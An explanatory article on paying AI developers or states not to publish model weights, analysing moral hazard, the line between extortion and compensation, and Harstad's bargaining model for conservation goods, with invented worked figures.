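# Paying developers and states not to release AI model weights: moral hazard and extortion

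## What would it mean to pay someone not to release model weights?

A restraint payment is money or another benefit that a government, coalition or fund gives the holder of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model in return for not publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Governments have offered similar bargains before. They pay landowners to leave forests standing, and the United States and its partners offered first North Korea and later Iran material benefits in exchange for limits on their nuclear programmes. All such bargains face the objection that paying someone not to do harm also rewards the ability to do it. If holders learn that they can get money by making a believable threat of release, some may threaten a release they would never have made, and others may build models just to make the threat.

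Economists call this problem moral hazard, a term from insurance, where cover against a loss can make the policyholder less careful to avoid it. With restraint payments, moral hazard means that a promised payment tends to make its recipients, or others, behave in the way that triggers payment. Extortion, a narrower term, means demanding payment to refrain from a harmful act that the actor would not otherwise carry out, or has prepared only to get paid. By this definition, a company that meant to publish its model for ordinary commercial reasons and accepts compensation for holding back is not an extortionist, although an outsider may struggle to tell the difference.

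### Weights and open release

A developer trains a model by running an enormous calculation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output becomes useful. The finished weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Training the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

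Many developers keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send questions, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can then watch for misuse, turn a customer away, or fix a fault for everyone at once. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have done with some of their models. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that the label overstates how much developers disclose, since many keep the training data and code to themselves.

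Open release lets a small team adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, lets a user with sensitive records run it without sending them to anyone, and lets outside researchers look for flaws. But it also lets a malicious user remove the safeguards. A model is trained to refuse to help with a cyberattack, and someone who has the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs little, and the developer cannot see it happen.

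Open release has no "undo" function, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that somebody else saved. The payer therefore has to pay before any release, based on a forecast of harm. One lapse ends the arrangement for good, so ten years of payments followed by a release buy only a ten-year delay.

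Paying someone not to release model weights buys a promise about future conduct. The holder keeps the model and can go on using it, sell access to it through an API, and publish it later if the payments stop or someone else offers more. A government can buy a dangerous factory and demolish it, but it can't reliably eliminate a model by buying the weights. They cost almost nothing to copy, and no inspection could prove that the seller had not kept a duplicate.

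### Who would pay whom, and in what

The obvious candidate for payment is a company that has trained a powerful model and has a policy of publishing its weights, or is considering publishing them. A state could also hold the weights, through a government laboratory or through its control over firms on its territory. A thief would be the least appealing candidate, because he might hold one of the most capable models with none of the reputation, legal exposure or customers that make a company cautious. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

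The payer might be the government of a country that expects to suffer from a release, a coalition of such governments, or a fund set up by industry or philanthropists. Much of the harm people fear from released models, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, crosses borders. A country that pays for restraint therefore also protects countries that pay nothing, which gives each government a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

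Payment does not have to be in cash. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the benefits that leading AI states and companies could share into development resources such as computing power and data, access to finished AI systems, and a portion of the profits. A state under sanctions might care more about having them lifted. Recipients may prefer cash because they can spend it on anything, but the payer cannot get it back. API access is easy for the payer to switch off. Computing power is the most problematic form of payment, because the recipient can use it to train a stronger model, which the payer would have more reason to pay to keep unreleased.

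### Why one release undoes everyone else's restraint

Suppose ten organisations have models of about the same ability, and nine keep their weights private. If the tenth publishes its weights, anyone in the world can download a model with the dangerous capability, and the other nine have at most delayed its spread. According to Özcan and colleagues, a mild version of this situation already exists, since one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation beforehand, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

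The same logic applies to proposals to halt AI development altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, roughly estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These figures do not carry over directly to the release of weights, because they concern the building of more powerful systems and AI has moved quickly since the paper was written, but in both cases the least cautious party determines how long the delay lasts.

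A government can forbid its own companies to publish model weights and regulate what they sell, but it has no such power over a foreign state, a company under that state's protection, or a thief in an unknown place. Any of them can cancel the effect of its domestic rules. The case for payment is that an offer might influence actors the government cannot command. But their ability to defeat the rules from outside its authority also gives them great bargaining power as holdouts, actors that stay outside an agreement, often because the last to join can demand the most.

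It also makes the value of restraint depend on what others have already released. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term marginal risk for the danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Once an equally capable model is public, the marginal risk of a second release may be close to zero, in which case paying the second holder for restraint wastes money. (The report also cautions that many releases, each adding a little danger, can add up to a large increase.) Paying therefore makes sense only if the payer can reach agreements with all the holders who matter.

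### What proposals for AI agreements offer

Researchers have given some thought to rewards in international AI policy, mostly as benefit-sharing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found several inducements for states to sign. Some proposals would set up a joint international laboratory. Others would share AI technology and resources with countries far from the frontier, or have certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones to make staying out expensive.

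*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out the fullest version of the bargain, modelled loosely on the nuclear order of the 1950s and 1960s. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous capabilities away from non-members. O'Keefe describes the shared benefits as compensation for the burdens of regulation and nonproliferation. They might include subsidised use of models, computing capacity or cash. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its supply of advanced chips. Access to chips is also the main incentive in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), which proposes that states without certified regulation be unable to import them.

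Other authors rely more on pressure. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would impose economic sanctions if those offers were not enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the NATO states and China would sign, and expects them to press the remaining capable states to do the same.

None of these proposals is a restraint payment in the strict sense. They would give states benefits for joining a general system of rules, not pay a particular company or government to keep a particular set of weights private. No public scheme of direct restraint payments appears to exist. Dennis and colleagues judge that even current benefit-sharing initiatives are too small or too exclusive to count as a comprehensive global scheme.

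The proposals also offer little on extortion. O'Keefe comes nearest, warning that a recipient might defect from the agreement and keep the shared chips and model weights. But that concerns cheating after the bargain, and it leaves open why the recipient was worth bargaining with. Dennis and colleagues devote a section to coercion of the recipient by the giver, in which a leading AI state makes a poorer country dependent on its systems and then threatens to cut them off. They do report that in some models of AI competition, sharing technology with a lagging state improves its chance of winning and so draws it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Elsewhere in the discussion of benefit-sharing, the central problem appears only in a passing remark that a state expecting rewards for slowing down might first speed up to have something to sell.

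*Chips for Peace* reduces the problem because a country could not raise its share of the benefits by becoming more dangerous. Most states could join, and the benefits would go especially to countries that would otherwise gain little from AI, many of which have no powerful model to threaten anyone with. A restraint payment cannot offer this protection because it goes to those who are able to do the damage.

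### Three ways to regret a payment

Suppose a couple with a new baby pays the teenager next door $50 a month not to play the drums in the evening.

In the second month, the teenager asks for 80. The drums are still in the garage, the baby still needs to sleep, and the teenager now knows that the parents will pay for quiet. A holder of model weights is in the same position after every payment, because it still has the files.

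A boy across the street hears about the arrangement. He has no interest in music, but he buys a second-hand drum kit and leaves the window open, hoping to be paid too. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending effort to capture a payment rather than to produce anything of value. The money he spent on the drums is wasted, and the parents now have two drummers to deal with. With AI, the imitator might be a company or a state that spends millions on a model in order to be paid not to release its weights.

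Or perhaps the teenager was about to give up the drums for football, in which case the money bought evenings that would have been quiet anyway. The baseline is what the holder of the weights would have done if no payment had been on offer. If the holder would have kept the weights private anyway, the payment buys nothing. This can happen without any dishonesty. The teenager may never have threatened anyone, and may simply have accepted an offer of money.

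A payer can have any one of these problems without the others. For example, a teenager who never asks for more money can still inspire the boy across the street to seek payment too.

### An example in figures

In this example, which uses invented figures that later sections return to, a company is considering an open-weight release of a powerful model. The release value, M, is what the company would gain by releasing the weights rather than keeping them private, perhaps through reputation or customers for related services. Here M is 40 million dollars. The harm from release, V, is what the payer would lose if the weights were released, here 400 million dollars. The price, P, is the size of the restraint payment.

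Any price between 40 million and 400 million dollars leaves both sides better off than a release would. At a price of 100 million, the company makes 60 million more than it would have by releasing the weights, and the payer spends 100 million to avoid a loss of 400 million. Whatever the price, their combined gain is V − M, or 360 million.

The holder has some influence over V. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can protect a model against harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer who skips this filtering makes a release more harmful, which raises the most a payer would be willing to pay.

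The last figure is the build cost, k, which is what a newcomer must spend to have a model whose release would matter. In the example, k is 60 million dollars. If a newcomer would also gain 40 million from releasing, it would lose 20 million by building a model to release, so nobody does. But a newcomer who confidently expects to be paid 100 million for not releasing comes out 40 million ahead.

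## How can a payer tell extortion from fair compensation?

A company with a long record of open releases and a newcomer that built its model in the hope of a payment would both tell the payer that they will publish their weights unless they are paid. The payer wants to compensate the first and refuse the second, so it has to know what each would have done if nobody had ever offered money. Both have a strong incentive to misrepresent this.

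### Threats and offers

Philosophers have argued about how to tell threats from offers since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The two share the same form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure. The difference lies in the baseline, the situation the listener would otherwise have been in. Someone who keeps her wallet normally walks home unhurt, so the robber makes her worse off than the baseline if she refuses. Someone who doesn't buy a holiday normally doesn't get one, so a travel agent who sends her away leaves her no worse off.

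If the payer refuses, the holder publishes the model weights, and in the running example the payer loses 400 million dollars. If the holder was going to publish anyway, the proposal leaves the payer no worse off, and the holder is offering to give something up. If the weights would otherwise have stayed private, the holder is threatening the payer with a loss it would never have suffered.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which covers both what will probably happen and what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does him a favour. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but most people would call it a threat because nobody should be beating him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer.

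A demand for money not to release model weights can be an offer when compared with what the company was expected to do (the predicted baseline) and a threat when compared with what it ought to do (the moral baseline), or the reverse. Suppose a company fully intends to publish a model that would help amateurs make a biological weapon. Its demand is an offer on the predicted baseline. But if publishing the model is wrong, the payer was already entitled to the company not publishing it, so the demand is a threat on the moral baseline, even if the company sincerely intends to publish. Now suppose another company makes the same demand over a harmless and useful model that it never planned to publish. Its demand is a threat on the predicted baseline but not on the moral one, because publishing the model would not be wrong. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a company and still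 disagree about whether it is making a threat, because they use different baselines.

Later writers tried to settle which baseline to use. Alan Wertheimer chose a moral one, under which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate her rights. Michael Gorr let the recipient's preferences decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out the awkward result that, on Gorr's view, if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones. By that standard, nearly every restraint payment would be coerced, since a payer would always prefer to get restraint for nothing.

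David Zimmerman looked at how the recipient of an offer came to be in a weak position. He argued that an employer who offers islanders starvation wages is making a coercive offer if the employer also stops them from building boats to leave. By this argument, the payer might be the one doing the coercing if, for example, a government cuts off a developer's supply of chips and then offers to restore it in return for restraint.

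The predicted baseline matters most in deciding whether to pay, because it determines whether the payment changes anything. The moral baseline affects whether the holder deserves the money and whether a government could defend the payment to its voters.

Berman's criminal-law analysis in *Blackmail* (2011) starts from the principle that people may ordinarily threaten to do anything they are allowed to do. He classes a conditional threat as bargaining if the threatened act is permitted and as extortion if it is forbidden. Blackmail is an exception, because the threat is wrong although the act is not, as when someone demands money to keep quiet about an affair. Where publishing weights is lawful, "pay us or we publish" would legally be bargaining or, at worst, blackmail. Legality does not show whether the holder would have published without the prospect of money, which a payer still needs to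 know.

### The developer's case

Supporters of open release would reject the comparison with a robber. Published weights are a public good in the economist's sense, because one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and the developer can't keep anyone out. Hospitals and researchers benefit, as do start-ups, which can build on a published model without worrying that a supplier will raise its prices or close their accounts. Little of this benefit reaches the developer, so the release value, M, leaves most of it out.

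Suppose that a release would be worth 500 million dollars to such users. If the payer pays the company 100 million not to release the weights, the two share a gain of 360 million. The users, who took no part in the bargain, lose 500 million. The world is therefore 140 million dollars worse off, even though both parties to the bargain gain.

The developer makes a sacrifice too. Some of its engineers may have joined because it publishes its work, and outside programmers may have built tools expecting a next version. If the developer accepts money to withhold a model, it may find it hard to attract either group again. The harm from release is only predicted, perhaps by a government whose own companies would welcome less competition. From the developer's point of view, the payer is interfering with a lawful and useful activity and ought to compensate the developer for the loss.

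This argument is strong where the benefits are broad and the marginal risk is small, and in those cases the payer should probably not be buying restraint at all. It weakens as the danger grows, because benefiting some people does not give a developer the right to endanger others. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked whether people living near a factory must compensate the owner for banning an efficient but possibly dangerous process, and answered "Surely not." He thought that an owner with other profitable ways to work is owed nothing for losing the best one, but that someone with no other way to earn a living might have a claim. By this reasoning, a company that can sell access through an API would have a poor case for compensation, and a small laboratory that earns its living by customising its own open models would have a better one. But Nozick was discussing people whom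 the neighbours could forbid to act, and a payer with no authority over the holder of the weights may have to pay for restraint even where it owes nothing.

### Three holders, one announcement

Nozick also considered a neighbour who plans to put up an ugly structure on his own land. If the neighbour wants the structure, paying him not to build it is a productive exchange, from which both sides gain. If he does not want it and planned it only to be paid for dropping it, the buyer gets relief from a threat that would not exist without the chance of a sale.

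Under Nozick's test, an exchange is unproductive if one party would be no worse off in a world where everyone knew such sales were impossible. In the running example, a payer who buys restraint for 100 million dollars from a company that really would publish its weights is 300 million better off than if the sale were impossible. If the company would have kept them private anyway, the payer is 100 million worse off.

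The neighbour who wants to build is like a genuine releaser, a holder that would publish its model if no one offered to pay it not to. The insincere neighbour could be either of two kinds of holder, which a payer has to tell apart. A bluffer would keep its model private anyway, perhaps because it earns its income by selling access and would lose 30 million dollars by giving the weights away. A speculator has built a model, or prepared one for release, only to collect a payment.

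The speculator is easy to mistake for a genuine releaser because its warning that it will publish may be true. In the running example, a newcomer would lose money by building a model just to release it, since building costs 60 million dollars and publishing gets only 40 million back. But once the speculator has spent the 60 million, it is better off publishing than withholding the model unpaid, so it will publish if the payer refuses. On the day of the demand, it will therefore behave just like a genuine releaser, even though it would not have built the model without the hope of payment.

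| Holder | If nobody had ever offered payment | If the payer refuses today | What a payment buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine releaser | Publishes | Publishes | One release avoided |
| Bluffer | Keeps the weights private | Keeps the weights private | Nothing |
| Speculator | Never builds or prepares the model | Publishes | Relief from a danger that the hope of payment created |

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, drew a distinction that covers part of this. He used "threat" for a declaration that the speaker will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes, and preferred "warning" if the speaker would have good reason to do it anyway. A householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, and one who says he will shoot is making a threat. Similarly, the bluffer makes a threat, while the genuine releaser and the speculator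 give warnings, although the speculator has spent 60 million dollars to be able to do so honestly.

All three would put out much the same press release, saying that they believe in openness and plan to publish in the spring, but would listen to proposals. The genuine releaser would be telling the truth, and the other two would copy the statement because they lose nothing by doing so.

Nozick thought that someone paid not to do something could fairly charge only for what he gives up. For example, an author who comes across a secret while researching a book may ask for the royalties he would lose by leaving it out, but not for the most that the person it would embarrass would pay. By this standard, a genuine releaser could charge about 40 million dollars, even if the payer would spend more. That amount can include money that others would have given the releaser to publish the weights, such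 as a sponsor's grant.

*Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness* (Wysocki, 2024) argues that a consistent libertarian should forbid unproductive exchanges only when they are fraudulent, and that whether a blackmail proposal is fraudulent depends on the blackmailer's intention when he makes it. On that view, a bluffer that lies about its plans is the clearest offender, while a speculator that means to publish might be doing nothing the law should forbid.

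### When would a holder carry out the threat?

A demand for payment works only if the payer thinks refusal might lead to a release. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) modelled a threatener who cannot commit himself in advance. They found that he can extract nothing if carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, because the victim expects him not to follow through. The bluffer who would lose $30 million by publishing is in this position, provided the payer knows about the loss.

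Their model also assumes that the threatener can carry out the threat only once, which fits model weights well. After releasing an AI model's weights, the holder can no longer be paid to withhold them, so a holder that gains nothing from publication itself would lose its only leverage by releasing them.

A holder with more models to come may have reason to carry out its threat, because it has a reputation to protect. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that carrying out a threat can be worthwhile if it makes later threats more believable. A developer might lose 30 million dollars by publishing this year's model and recover the money when the payer takes next year's demand seriously. Schelling also recommended breaking a threat into a series of lesser ones, so that carrying out the first few shows that the rest are serious. A developer could do this by publishing a minor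 model before demanding money for a major one.

Looking unreasonable can also make a threat more convincing. Schelling wrote that a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets 10 dollars is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Similarly, a threat to release weights may be more convincing from a nearly bankrupt company, or one whose founder believes fervently in openness, than from a prosperous firm with careful lawyers.

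A bluffer can get paid just by leaving the payer unsure whether it would release the weights. If a release would cost the payer 400 million dollars and restraint costs 45 million, paying makes sense whenever the chance of release is above 11.25%.

### What it costs not to know

Each holder has what economists call private information about its plans and release value, which the payer can only guess at. Suppose ten holders announce releases. Four mean it, each with a release value of 40 million dollars, and six are bluffing. If the payer could tell them apart, it would offer 45 million to each of the four and spend 180 million. Otherwise, it pays all ten and spends 450 million to stop four releases, or 112.5 million per release avoided, with 270 million going to the six bluffers.

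People who design payments for good behaviour use the term "additionality" for whether a payment brings about something that would not otherwise have happened. Only four of the ten payments here are additional.

It might still be a good bargain. If each of the four releases would do a separate 400 million dollars of harm, the payer has spent 450 million to avoid 1.6 billion. But if the models have about the same abilities, the later releases add little risk, and the payer has spent 450 million to avoid a loss of about 400 million. Paying only the four would have been well worth it even then, but paying the bluffers too brought the total above the harm avoided.

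Cutting the price makes matters worse. At 30 million dollars each, all six bluffers accept because they give up nothing. The four genuine releasers would each lose 10 million by agreeing, so they refuse and publish. The payer spends 180 million dollars and prevents no releases. This is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the people the payer least wants. Insurers face it when a policy appeals most to customers who expect to claim.

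Raising the price brings the genuine releasers back, but the payer has to raise it for everyone. If one of the four values release at 90 million dollars because it believes in openness, the payer would have to offer all ten holders more than that, for a total above 900 million. The holders most likely to publish are also the hardest to persuade with money, and a developer who thinks openness is a duty might refuse any sum.

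### Evidence that could separate them

Schelling illustrated the difficulty with a house sale, adapting an example from the founders of game theory. The seller will accept anything above 10. One buyer would pay up to 15 and another up to 25, so the richer buyer could gain by paying the poorer one as much as 5 to stay out of the bidding. But the poorer buyer cannot convincingly show that the house is worth 15 to him, even if it is, and speculators who have never wanted a house can make the same claim. Schelling concluded that actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than talk.

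Past releases are the most obvious actions to look at. A developer that has repeatedly published its best models has given up revenue that a bluffer would have kept. The payer has to compare models of similar standing, because a company may give away small models as advertising while it sells access to the large ones. A break with past practice doesn't prove bad faith, since a developer that used to keep its weights private may have found an honest reason to publish. Harry Frankfurt similarly objected to treating the usual course of events as the baseline, and the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

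A developer's business model helps show whether releasing a model would be profitable. A company that sells hardware or hosting may profit when more people run its models, whereas one that depends on API subscriptions would compete with its own product. The licences on a developer's earlier models also help, because a developer that let anyone use them commercially gave away more than one that reserved commercial rights.

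An honest holder can also open its accounts. Schelling noted that it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one, and audited books can support an honest claim about costs or income. A holder that really planned to release its weights could show the payer its revenue forecasts with and without the release. A holder that was bluffing would have to forge them, and the contract could make forgery riskier by requiring repayment if an auditor discovered it. This works better with companies than with governments, which seldom let foreigners inspect their plans.

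However, costly evidence can be manufactured. In the house example, Schelling pointed out that a speculator could bind himself by contract to pay up to 22 for a house he does not want. He would then be a real bidder, and easier to believe than the honest buyer, because others can check a contract more easily than a person's wish to own a house. A holder of model weights could do the same by signing an agreement to pay a partner 50 million dollars if it fails to publish by June. Any auditor could then confirm that withholding the weights would cost it 50 million dollars.

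The best defence against staged evidence is to check its date. A hosting contract or a promise to customers is good evidence of what the holder meant to do if it predates any talk of payment, but weak evidence if it was made a month after the payer announced its fund. The payer should therefore collect such evidence before revealing that it is willing to pay.

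## Why might one payer and one holder fail to reach a lasting bargain?

Suppose the payer knows that it is dealing with a genuine releaser. In the running example, releasing the weights is worth 40 million dollars to the holder and would do 400 million dollars of harm, so the two should quickly agree on a price in between. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2011) shows why they might not, even when neither side hides anything.

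The economist Harstad wanted to explain why rich countries had not bought the tropical forests they wanted to save. A car buyer has to pay before he can drive, but someone who wants a forest left standing already has what he wants every day the owner doesn't cut it down, so he is in no hurry to pay. The owner will wait too, but only while she expects to be paid. Harstad calls something like this a "conservation good", and his examples include works of art, ruins and hostages. Unreleased model weights fit the description because the payer only wants the company to keep them unpublished.

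He illustrates the problem with a Roman legend. A woman offered King Tarquinius Superbus nine books of prophecy at a steep price, and he refused. She burned three and asked the same price for the other six, and he laughed at her. She burned three more, and he paid the original price for the last three.

### Why no steady plan works

The model divides time into periods, say a year each. In each period, the payer first decides whether to approach the holder. If it does, the holder names a price, which the payer accepts or refuses. If they make no deal, the holder either releases the weights or waits. A sale or a release ends the game. Otherwise, the next period begins from the same position. Both sides prefer money sooner, so the model includes a discount factor, d. If d is 0.9, 100 million dollars next year is worth 90 million today.

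With only one period, there is no difficulty. The payer knows that the holder will release the weights unless it is paid, because release is worth 40 million dollars to the holder, so the payer will pay any set price below 400 million.

Suppose the game continues indefinitely and the price is 150 million. If the payer is sure to buy next year, the holder should wait, because 150 million in a year is worth 135 million today. But if the holder is sure to wait, the payer can safely put off buying year after year. If the payer is never going to buy, the holder should release the weights and take its 40 million. But if the holder is sure to release them, the payer should buy immediately to avoid losing 400 million, which leads back to the first case.

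An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In the 2011 model, the only equilibrium that doesn't involve chance is one in which the payer never buys and the holder always releases. This result depends on the holder being able to set the price. If a release is otherwise certain, the holder can ask for the full 400 million, and a payer that would lose 400 million either way has no reason to contact the holder. Harstad (2012), a later draft under the same title, begins with a simpler case in which the price is fixed in advance. That equilibrium then disappears, because a payer would rather buy restraint for 150 million than accept a certain loss of 400 million.

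A deadline could make the payer buy, but Harstad (2013), in a further revision of the paper, points out that it would not survive renegotiation. Suppose both sides understand that the payer will buy only in year 1, year 14, year 27 and so on. If the payer misses the first date, the holder will release the weights at once, because 150 million dollars thirteen years away is worth only about 38 million today. The payer would therefore buy in year 1 if the dates were fixed. But once the payer had missed the first date, both sides would gain by moving the next one forward to year 2, and a payer that foresees this will miss the deadline on purpose. Harstad therefore concentrates on plans that depend only on whether the good still exists, not on dates or past behaviour.

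### The odds of a deal

In the remaining equilibrium, the payer buys with probability b in each period, and if it doesn't, the holder releases the weights with probability c. Each probability has to make the other side indifferent between acting and waiting.

For the holder, releasing now is worth M. Waiting brings P next period with probability b, and otherwise leaves the holder where it was, with a choice worth M. Setting M equal to d[bP + (1 − b)M] gives

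b = [M/(P − M)] × [(1 − d)/d].

For the payer, buying now costs P. Waiting costs V if the holder releases, and otherwise postpones the same cost by a period, which makes it worth dP. Setting P equal to cV + (1 − c)dP gives

c = (1 − d)P/(V − dP).

These formulas exclude any cost of guarding the weights. With M at $40 million, V at $400 million and d at 0.9, they give the following odds.

| Price (million dollars) | Chance per period that the payer buys | Chance that the holder releases if it doesn't | Share of cases that end in purchase |
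|---|---|---|---|
| 44.4 | 100% | 1.2% or more | 100% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 3.2% | 71% |
| 150 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 43% |
| 220 | 2.5% | 10.9% | 19% |
| 400 | 1.2% | 100% | 1.2% |

At a price of 150 million dollars, 57% of cases end in a release, even though a sale would leave both sides far better off. About half of cases remain unsettled after seven periods. A higher price makes delay more attractive to the payer, so it will buy only if the risk of release is greater. A higher price also makes the holder more willing to wait, even for a smaller chance of a sale. At 44.4 million, which is M/d, waiting a year for the money is worth no more to the holder than releasing now, and the payer can't risk a delay.

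The argument doesn't require governments to decide at random. Harstad gets similar results if the release value changes unpredictably from one period to the next and the holder publishes when it is high. A company might publish because a rival has just launched a product or a sponsor has come forward. The payer can't foresee such events, so the release looks random to the payer. The results also don't depend on decisions coming once a year. If both sides can act at any moment, the share of cases ending in purchase at 150 million dollars is about 38%.

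### Why the holder gains by raising its release value

Before anyone makes contact, the holder's expected gain is M/d, or 44.4 million dollars, at every price in the table. A higher price brings in more money if a sale takes place, but it makes a sale less likely by just enough to cancel the benefit. The payer's expected loss equals the price, so raising the price from 100 million to 150 million dollars adds 50 million to that loss without increasing the holder's expected gain.

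The holder's gain depends only on M and d, so the way to increase it is to raise M. A forest owner can do this by building logging roads, and a developer could sign up hosting partners for its open model or look for a sponsor who wants it published. If M rises from 40 million to 60 million dollars, the holder's expected gain rises from 44.4 million to 66.7 million. At a price of 150 million, the payer's chance of buying rises from 4% to 7.4% per period, because a holder with more to gain from release will wait only if a sale is more likely. A holder that lowered its release value, perhaps by cancelling its launch plans, would lose money.

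Raising M by 20 million dollars would be worth 20 million to the holder if no payer existed, and in the model it is worth 22.2 million. The prospect of payment therefore makes the investment only 11% more valuable, and that premium shrinks towards zero as the periods get shorter. Harstad calls the incentive strong partly because one might expect an owner hoping to sell to care less about timber she may never cut. The model gives good reason to think that a payment scheme won't weaken a holder's interest in making release profitable, but much less reason to think that it will greatly strengthen that interest.

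The holder's gain does not depend on V, so a developer would not profit from making its model more dangerous, for example by leaving harmful material in the training data. At a fixed price, greater danger would make the payer more eager to buy, and the holder would release less often. If the price rose with the danger, the payer would buy less often. This result holds only while the payer can delay. In a single meeting with no later chance to buy, a holder that names the price can charge the full V, and then it gains from every increase in the harm.

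In the model, holders also have less reason to find a profitable use for unreleased weights. Harstad finds that a forest owner who invests in ecotourism ends up worse off, because a buyer who knows she has a reason to keep the trees is less likely to pay her. Selling API access would put a developer in a similar position. Suppose publishing would bring in 60 million dollars but destroy an API business worth 20 million, so that the net release value is 40 million. The holder's total expected gain is 64.4 million, including the API business, compared with 66.7 million if the holder had no such business.

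Making release less profitable doesn't necessarily help the payer. Suppose the payer halves M to 20 million dollars, perhaps by keeping open models out of government contracts, while the price stays at 150 million. The holder is then more willing to wait, so the payer buys less often, and the share of cases that end in purchase drops from 43% to just under a quarter. The payer benefits only if the lower M also lowers the price.

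All of this assumes that the payer knows M. If it doesn't, a holder may pretend to value release more than it does. Eaton and Engers (1994) warn in *Threats and Promises* that such pretence can cause an attempt at influence to encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

### Restraint for rent

Selling a forest ends the bargaining because the buyer takes control of it from the person who might cut it down. A holder of model weights can always keep a copy, so the payer can only pay for restraint one period at a time.

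Harstad also analysed rental and found the same contradiction. A rent of 15 million dollars per period is worth 150 million if it continues for ever. At that rent, the payer rents in about 30% of periods, and the holder releases with a probability of 5.7% in each period without a rental. Half of all holders release their weights within about 17 periods. Almost every holder releases eventually because the danger returns whenever a contract expires, whereas in a sale market some forests are permanently safe. The payer would rent in every period only if the rent were as low as 4.4 million.

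Bargaining makes the problem worse. With equal bargaining power, the formulas in Harstad's 2013 version give a sale price of $220 million but a rent of $36.4 million per period, which is equivalent to a sale price of $364 million. Renting is more expensive because each rental protects the payer from the whole $400 million loss for only one period, after which the holder can bargain over the same loss again. At that rent, the payer rents in only 12% of periods and the holder releases the model in half of the rest, so more than two-thirds of models would be public within two periods.

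A longer contract would help. Ten periods would bring the equivalent price down to roughly 260 million dollars, and a very long contract would be almost as good as a sale, but both sides would have to keep to it. Harstad gives an example from the Solomon Islands, where villagers agreed to protect bottlenose dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute, a conservation group. After receiving little of the money, the villagers killed as many as 900 dolphins. A legislature that votes its budget every year could easily fall behind on its payments in the same way.

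The holder might also take the money and release the weights anyway. Shavell and Spier studied a threatener who would benefit from carrying out his threat and can't commit to refraining once he has been paid. If both sides know when their dealings will end, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. A last payment would be useless because nothing would restrain him after it. Without a last payment, the one before it would be useless too, and so on back to the first. If there is no fixed end, a stream of payments can restrain him because he would lose all the later ones by carrying out the threat. In the running example, future payments of 4.4 million dollars a period are worth 40 million today, just enough to match the release value.

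The harm from releasing a particular model fades as others of equal ability become public, so a contract for its weights might need to last only a few years, whereas a forest needs protection for ever. That favours rental, provided nobody knows exactly when the danger will have passed. If both sides knew the date, the holder would have little reason to keep the weights private after the final payment. Expecting this, the payer could refuse to make that payment, and the same reasoning could then undo each earlier one.

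A payer who buys restraint one period at a time also has to keep paying for as long as anyone wants a release. Harstad (2022), in *The Conservation Multiplier*, notes that a donor has to pay for conservation in every period, while a lobby that wants a resource exploited has to succeed only once. Changes of leadership add to the problem. A government that expects its successor to cut the forest has less reason to preserve it, so the forest is cut sooner. The same could happen at a company whose chief executive expects the next one to publish the weights.

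Harstad's main case is Brazil, which cut deforestation sharply between 2005 and 2012 and received 1.2 billion dollars from Norway in return. In 2019, under a new Brazilian president, the two governments disagreed over how much say Brazil should have in spending the money, and Norway suspended its funding. Harstad reports that deforestation was high under that president. The case shows how quickly a rental arrangement can lapse when the holder's government changes, but not how much deforestation the payments prevented, because Brazil's own policies drove much of the change in both directions.

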